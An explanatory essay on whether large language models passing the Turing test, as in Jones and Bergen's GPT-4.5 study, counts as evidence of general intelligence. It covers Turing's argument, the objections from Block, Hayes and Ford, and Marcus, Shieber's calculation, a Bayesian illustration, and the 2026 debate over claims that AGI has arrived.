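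They think the test can provide evidence about intelligence, but that no single test could be decisive and a pass should be considered alongside other kinds of evidence. Many AI benchmarks use fixed questions, so a model may score well because it has memorised answers or learned shortcuts. A human interrogator can change the subject or press on a weak point, although the San Diego interrogators seldom did this to test reasoning.

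Jones and Bergen's wording became more cautious between the March 2025 preprint and the May 2026 version in PNAS. The preprint's title stated that large language models pass "the Turing test", which the published title narrows to "a standard three-party Turing test". They introduced Turing's proposal in the preprint as "a very general measure of intelligence", but in PNAS they call it an operational replacement for the question of whether machines can think.

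The new abstract limits the finding to "short interactions" and adds that the results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence. However, the preprint stated outright that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, while the PNAS version weakens this to "one interpretation". Journalists who covered the study in the spring of 2025 had only the preprint, with its broader title.

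## Arguments over whether a pass is evidence of general intelligence

Jones and Bergen think a pass can be some evidence of intelligence, which is a much weaker claim than that it shows AGI. Getting from a pass to AGI takes three steps:

1. Interrogators cannot tell the machine from a person in a text conversation.
2. The machine is therefore as intelligent as a person.
3. Its intelligence is therefore general, which makes it AGI.

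In the San Diego experiments, people could not reliably tell suitably prompted models from humans in short chats. The dispute is over the two conclusions discussed below.

### Turing's case for trusting conversation

Turing's best argument for treating a good conversationalist as intelligent is his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In 1949 Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. He added that the same is true of other people, and that we avoid the problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Anyone who accepts conversation as evidence of thought in a person but not in a machine therefore needs a reason for the difference.

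Turing meant the test to involve more than small talk. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet used "a summer's day" rather than "a spring day". The machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Oral examiners ask such follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands something or has merely learnt it by rote. A machine that could keep answering them this well on any subject would be hard to dismiss.

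In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a reason for treating machines differently from people. A glance is usually enough to tell that the fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. Maudlin argues that it similarly matters whether a reply came from a human brain or from a machine that engineers built. This is a good point about GPT-4.5, which had instructions to imitate a person. But it only makes conversation weaker evidence of a machine's intelligence, and doesn't show that the machine lacks it.

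Whether a pass is evidence of general intelligence, rather than just intelligence, depends on the range of abilities a conversation tests. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. Graham Oppy and David Dowe reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* that conversation, unlike sucking up dust, draws on many things, including memory, simple arithmetic, the rules of games and some knowledge of politics. They find it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the imitation game and bad at everything else.

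Their reply works if interrogators use the freedom Turing's rules give them to probe those abilities, but few did in San Diego. GPT-4.5 did have many of the abilities Oppy and Dowe list, though the evidence for that comes mostly from other tests.

### Fluency, gullibility and the wrong goal

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell compared fluent language with chess in *Science* in 2024, arguing that neither is "conclusive proof of general intelligence" (quoted in Shein). Chess seemed to require broad intelligence until programs that could do nothing else beat the best human players. LLMs are plainly less narrow than chess programs, but the comparison shows that a system can have an impressive human skill without the rest of human ability.

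Marcus goes further and calls the Turing test a test of human gullibility. Several speakers took a similar view in October 2025, at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall thought Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, said a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. Marcus told the meeting that society was betting heavily on AGI being close, in large part because LLMs arguably pass the test.

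Gullibility can't be the whole explanation for the San Diego result. The interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, and they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human about three times as often as ELIZA. The same sort of people judged both, so most of that gap must come from differences between the machines. Marcus's objection is stronger as a point about what people mistake for intelligence, since much of GPT-4.5's success came from its style of writing.

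In 2014 Marcus proposed replacing the test with a "comprehension challenge". A system would watch a television programme or video and answer questions about it. For example, the system might have to follow four seasons of the drama *Succession* and explain who is lying to whom. Nobody has fully built the test. The questions would need constant updating, because reviews and analyses appear online within hours of a broadcast, and Marcus put the cost at $25 million to $50 million. In 2025 he was willing to bet that no existing system would come close to human performance. The challenge would test understanding more directly than a chat about someone's day, but it too would cover only part of what AGI requires.

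Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that passing the Turing test was not a sensible goal for AI. One of their reasons, according to Oppy and Dowe, is that the test is meant to establish the absence of a difference. If the judges find none, a critic can always say that they didn't look hard enough or ask the right questions, so the question is never settled. GPT-4.5's result partly escapes this objection because its win rate was well above chance, but critics can still ask whether expert judges would have identified it as a machine if given an hour.

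Hayes and Ford also complained that many humans would fail, because the interrogator must always call one of the players a machine. Oppy and Dowe answer that a person who loses has not shown a lack of intelligence, whereas a machine can show its intelligence by winning. They are right about people who lose, since nobody thinks the human witnesses who lost to GPT-4.5 were less intelligent for it. But if the way people chat can make them lose, a machine can also win partly because of how it chats.

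A test can be a poor goal for research and still provide evidence, so Hayes and Ford's advice about what to build doesn't settle how much a pass should count.

### Block's machine

Another objection would apply even if the judges were excellent and the questions covered everything. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. By intelligence he meant something like having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than someone else. His example is an imaginary machine that works like this:

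1. Programmers write out every possible conversation, up to some length such as an hour, in which the machine's side makes sense.
2. The interrogator types a message, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one and types its second line, B.
3. The interrogator answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth line.
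4. The machine repeats the search after each new message until time runs out.

Block's hypothetical machine would have a sensible reply to anything, but it would only look up replies that its programmers had thought out in advance. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, it is logically possible to pass the test without any intelligence.

The main reply is that nobody could build this machine, because the list would grow too fast. If an interrogator had only 1,000 possible messages at each turn, the list would have to cover a million combinations after two turns and 10^30 after ten. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) calculated the physical limit by generously assuming that the universe can store 10^200 bits. English carries about one bit per character, so the number of possible messages doubles with each character and exceeds 10^200 after about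 670 characters, which is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10^1000 times more than he assumed, the limit would be only about 800 words.

LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. By Shieber's formula, a lookup table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 43 characters, so LLaMa must do something other than look up a stored reply to every possible conversation.

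Shieber also explains how a limited number of questions can reveal a general ability. If a machine could respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines of questioning, its chance of succeeding on at least 75 of 100 chosen at random would be at most about 1 in 500. For at least 750 of 1,000, it would be at most about 1 in 10^27. But the calculation holds only if the questions are drawn from the whole range of possibilities. Shieber warns that if a judge keeps to topics that a system's programmers have prepared it for, the conversation is no evidence of its general capacities. Most of the San Diego interrogators made small talk, which suited the persona prompt well, although they weren't colluding with anyone.

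Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether another argument defeats the test. Oppy and Dowe point out that ruling out a giant lookup table doesn't rule out other ways of simulating intelligence without having it. Maudlin thinks the table's size is irrelevant because Block was asking what intelligence is. He adds that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, and cites LLMs as proof. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

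How much Block's argument matters for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means matching people across most or all cognitive tasks, a machine that did so would qualify however it worked. Block's example would then challenge the claim that the machine thinks, but not the claim that it is AGI. Maudlin rejects such definitions for that reason.

### How far a pass should change someone's mind

Oppy and Dowe take a middle position, reading Turing as proposing a test in which a pass makes intelligence more probable but doesn't prove it. How much more probable depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogator and the human witness are, and how many games are played. One short success against inexpert players might raise confidence a little, but later games could quickly reverse that. Success in many long games against varied and skilled opponents would be much stronger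 evidence.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

P(AGI given a pass) = P(pass if AGI) × P(AGI) / [P(pass if AGI) × P(AGI) + P(pass if not AGI) × P(not AGI)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is AGI, and that an AGI would pass 90% of the time. How much a pass should change the 10% estimate depends on how often systems that are not AGI would also pass.

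| Chance that a non-AGI system passes | Belief that the system is AGI after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the 60% case, the calculation is (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%, so a pass raises the probability that the system is AGI by only four percentage points. If AGI and non-AGI systems pass equally often, a pass doesn't change the probability.

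Nobody knows how often systems that aren't AGI would pass, and the rate depends on the rules. Very limited programs have sometimes done well in loose versions of the test. Eugene Goostman is the best-known example, and Oppy and Dowe note that a program called PC Therapist fooled half the judges in 1991 and that Cleverbot did even better in a 2011 demonstration. All of these trials were small. ELIZA failed under the stricter San Diego rules, but GPT-4.5 passed or failed depending on its prompt, which suggests that a pass under those rules doesn't distinguish AGI from other systems very well.

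An AGI might fail the Turing test. Oppy and Dowe mention a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, so an interrogator could expose it by asking whether it was a machine. A harder test, such as hours of questioning by experts, would make a pass stronger evidence of general intelligence if it excluded many more non-AGI systems than AGIs.

### The case that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues, the four scholars who hold that current LLMs are AGI, do not rest their case on a pass. In their Comment in *Nature*, published in February 2026, they write that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", in a passage that Daily Nous quotes. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence:

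- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The four scholars think that leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers. They argue that machines shouldn't have to reach the superhuman tier to count as generally intelligent, because hardly any humans reach it and we still credit people with general intelligence. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify despite its superhuman arithmetic, because it can do nothing else.

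This argument is much better than one based on a pass alone, since expert work in many fields is direct evidence of breadth. Patrick Lin, after a quick look, thought it depended crucially on behaviourism and the Turing test. He was right that it shares Turing's assumption that behaviour is the right kind of evidence, but the expert tier goes well beyond the Turing test.

Other replies on Daily Nous concern what the definition includes. The scholars' definition describes a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics object that LLMs have no body, the scholars answer that this objection is biased towards humans, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story finds this answer puzzling, because their definition uses humans as the standard and he counts motor control among human cognitive abilities. *Turing cycles*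 (2026), a blog post, makes a similar complaint, that the scholars slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

Will Conner, who stresses that he is not an expert, suggests that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while only answering questions. Conner considers this too brief an answer to a serious position. Martin Peterson found Chen and colleagues' article convincing.

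### What the 2026 dispute is about

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's evidence was that Astra could lay out a circuit board, build a 3D game and draft a tax return, and had helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

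Brockman also told reporters that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, which Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to say what would prove Brockman right or wrong.

Critics questioned whether Astra's test scores showed general intelligence. Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar environments, and 99% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to a task). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the success impressive but not proof of AGI, and suspected that the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He described this view as very tentative. Live Science reported in October that independent researchers and benchmark creators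 thought Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. As with GPT-4.5's persona, the argument is partly about how much credit the model deserves relative to the people who set it up.

Fried reports that Astra also set new records on several biology, chemistry, medical and physics evaluations. Such results are more direct evidence of whether a system reaches Chen and colleagues' expert tier than a chat is. Marcus suspected that Astra would do best in "verifiable domains", where someone can check the answers.

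He also wanted to see whether Astra could make progress on ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew when Astra came out, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

People can accept all of these results and still disagree about AGI. Suppose a model could answer PhD-level questions in several sciences but could not invent a better way to train AI. By Chen and colleagues' standard, that failure need not count against the model, because few people could invent one either. Someone who expects AGI to match human specialists at every cognitive task would consider the failure a serious gap.
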